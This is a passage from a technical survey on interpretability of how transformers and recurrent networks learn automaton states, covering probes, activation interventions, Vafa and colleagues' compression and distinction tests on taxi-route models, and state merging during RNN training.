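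Some of the trained models clearly showed the doubling pattern. The others first computed the parity of the final order, meaning whether it differs from the starting order by an odd or even number of swaps. They did this for all positions at once in the early layers, then found the rest of the answer in a tree-like way. When Li and colleagues replaced only part of these models' activations, the models made the expected error of giving orders with the wrong parity. Neither type of model simulated the automaton step by step.

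Probes and attention patterns supported the same conclusion. The length of the sequences for which probes could recover the correct order grew exponentially with layer depth. In the models that used the mixed method, probes could also read the parity from early layers, and some heads attended specifically to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. In the pure tree models, no layer before the last encoded the parity linearly.

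Both types give the right answers up to about the training length, but they fail differently on longer sequences. The mixed models start getting the full order wrong at lengths where they still get the parity right, while the tree models start getting both wrong at the same length and generally stay accurate on longer sequences than the mixed models do. Testing on long sequences could therefore distinguish the two types.

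Small changes in training, sometimes just in the order of the data, determined which method a model learnt. Pretrained Pythia models usually learnt the tree method, but learnt the mixed method if they were first trained to predict only the parity. The task and its automaton were the same each time, so neither determines the algorithm a model learns.

Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, since a different algorithm could move information through the layers in the same way. Huang and colleagues also intervene when they prune D-RASP programs, because pruning replaces signals with constants. Their method has the same limitation.

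### More precise interventions

A stronger test would replace the state and leave everything else unchanged. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes such a swap for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so have a more natural place for a state. The activation for a state e from one run is inserted into another run, where the next operation is r. If the model updates its state as an automaton does, it should move to r(e), the state that r produces from e. But the inserted vector may also carry other information, such as how far the computation has progressed, so a correct result doesn't prove that the model acted on the state alone.

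*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reduces this problem by pairing inputs that differ in one running count but have the same current symbol, later symbols and other tracked quantities. The paper acknowledges that the activations may still differ in other ways.

Step-by-step computation is much more plausible in a model that writes down its intermediate results. Such a model can read the current state from its own output, so it needs only enough layers to compute one transition. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity in this way, with a bias towards attending to recent positions, and the models kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies the internal mechanism of models that reason in written steps. Another test is to edit a written state and check whether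 the next one follows from the edited version. If it does, that would show that the model uses the text, but not how it computes the transition.

### Testing whether prefixes share a state

A model can also predict accurately without having a coherent set of states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players fill a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal if its column has room, and the game ends only when the grid is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions. Two different boards permit the same moves until a column is full, so testing only the next move would almost never show that the model ignores the board.

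They therefore test longer continuations, in two ways:

- The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. The model should permit the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states. The model should permit some continuations after one but not the other, and these should be the right ones.

The tests need only the model's outputs and the correct automaton. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as permitted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

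They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gives the start and the destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The correct automaton has to keep track of the current intersection and the destination. With 4,580 intersections, it has about 21 million states. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks:

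| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression: precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

In the distinction test, recall is the share of the correct distinguishing continuations that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

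The random-walk model shows how much results can differ from one measure to another. A probe could nearly always read the current intersection from the model's activations, and the model could distinguish different states. But when two routes with the same destination had reached the same intersection, half the time the model treated them as if they had reached different ones. L* would keep adding states for such a model.

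The compression test is strict. Two prefixes that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, so a pair scores zero if the test finds even one continuation that the model accepts after one prefix but not the other. This can happen when a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other. The score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong about half of the city.

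Vafa and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding detours, which replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns chosen at random and always left a way to reach the destination. Without detours, the shortest-route model produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being a detour, and to 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when three in four turns were detours. These results suggest that the inconsistent states matter in practice, although the random-walk model had also seen far more unusual routes in training.

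Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above others. A few random errors would not explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Large language models had similar problems with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but its compression score was only 0.21. This test compares two sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible and checks whether the model accepts the same further clues after both. The eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53. (The paper's text puts the highest score below 0.40, which contradicts its own table.)

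### States that merge in recurrent networks

Researchers can sometimes watch an automaton form as a recurrent network trains. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of all binary strings of up to ten symbols. During training, they repeatedly extracted an automaton by giving each distinct hidden vector its own state.

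At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, as if the network had memorised each answer. Then states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the network suddenly became correct on much longer strings, up to 10,000 symbols in one test. The final automaton had many more states than necessary, but standard minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

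van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the smoothness of the network. Suppose two strings have similar hidden vectors and need the same outputs, but the network is right about only one of them. Moving the wrong vector towards the right one then improves its output. Their analysis predicts that two states merge only if the training data require the same outputs after every continuation, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. It also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. With too little data or large weights, the networks still fitted the training strings but were no better than chance on longer ones.

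If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same hidden vector, the network gives the same outputs for both whatever input follows, so merging them has a lasting effect. In a transformer, as explained earlier, two strings that share a hidden vector can still lead to different outputs after further input.

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a single-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, but found no clear sign of it in the hidden layer. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell during training, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. They do not know whether this helps the transformer generalise.
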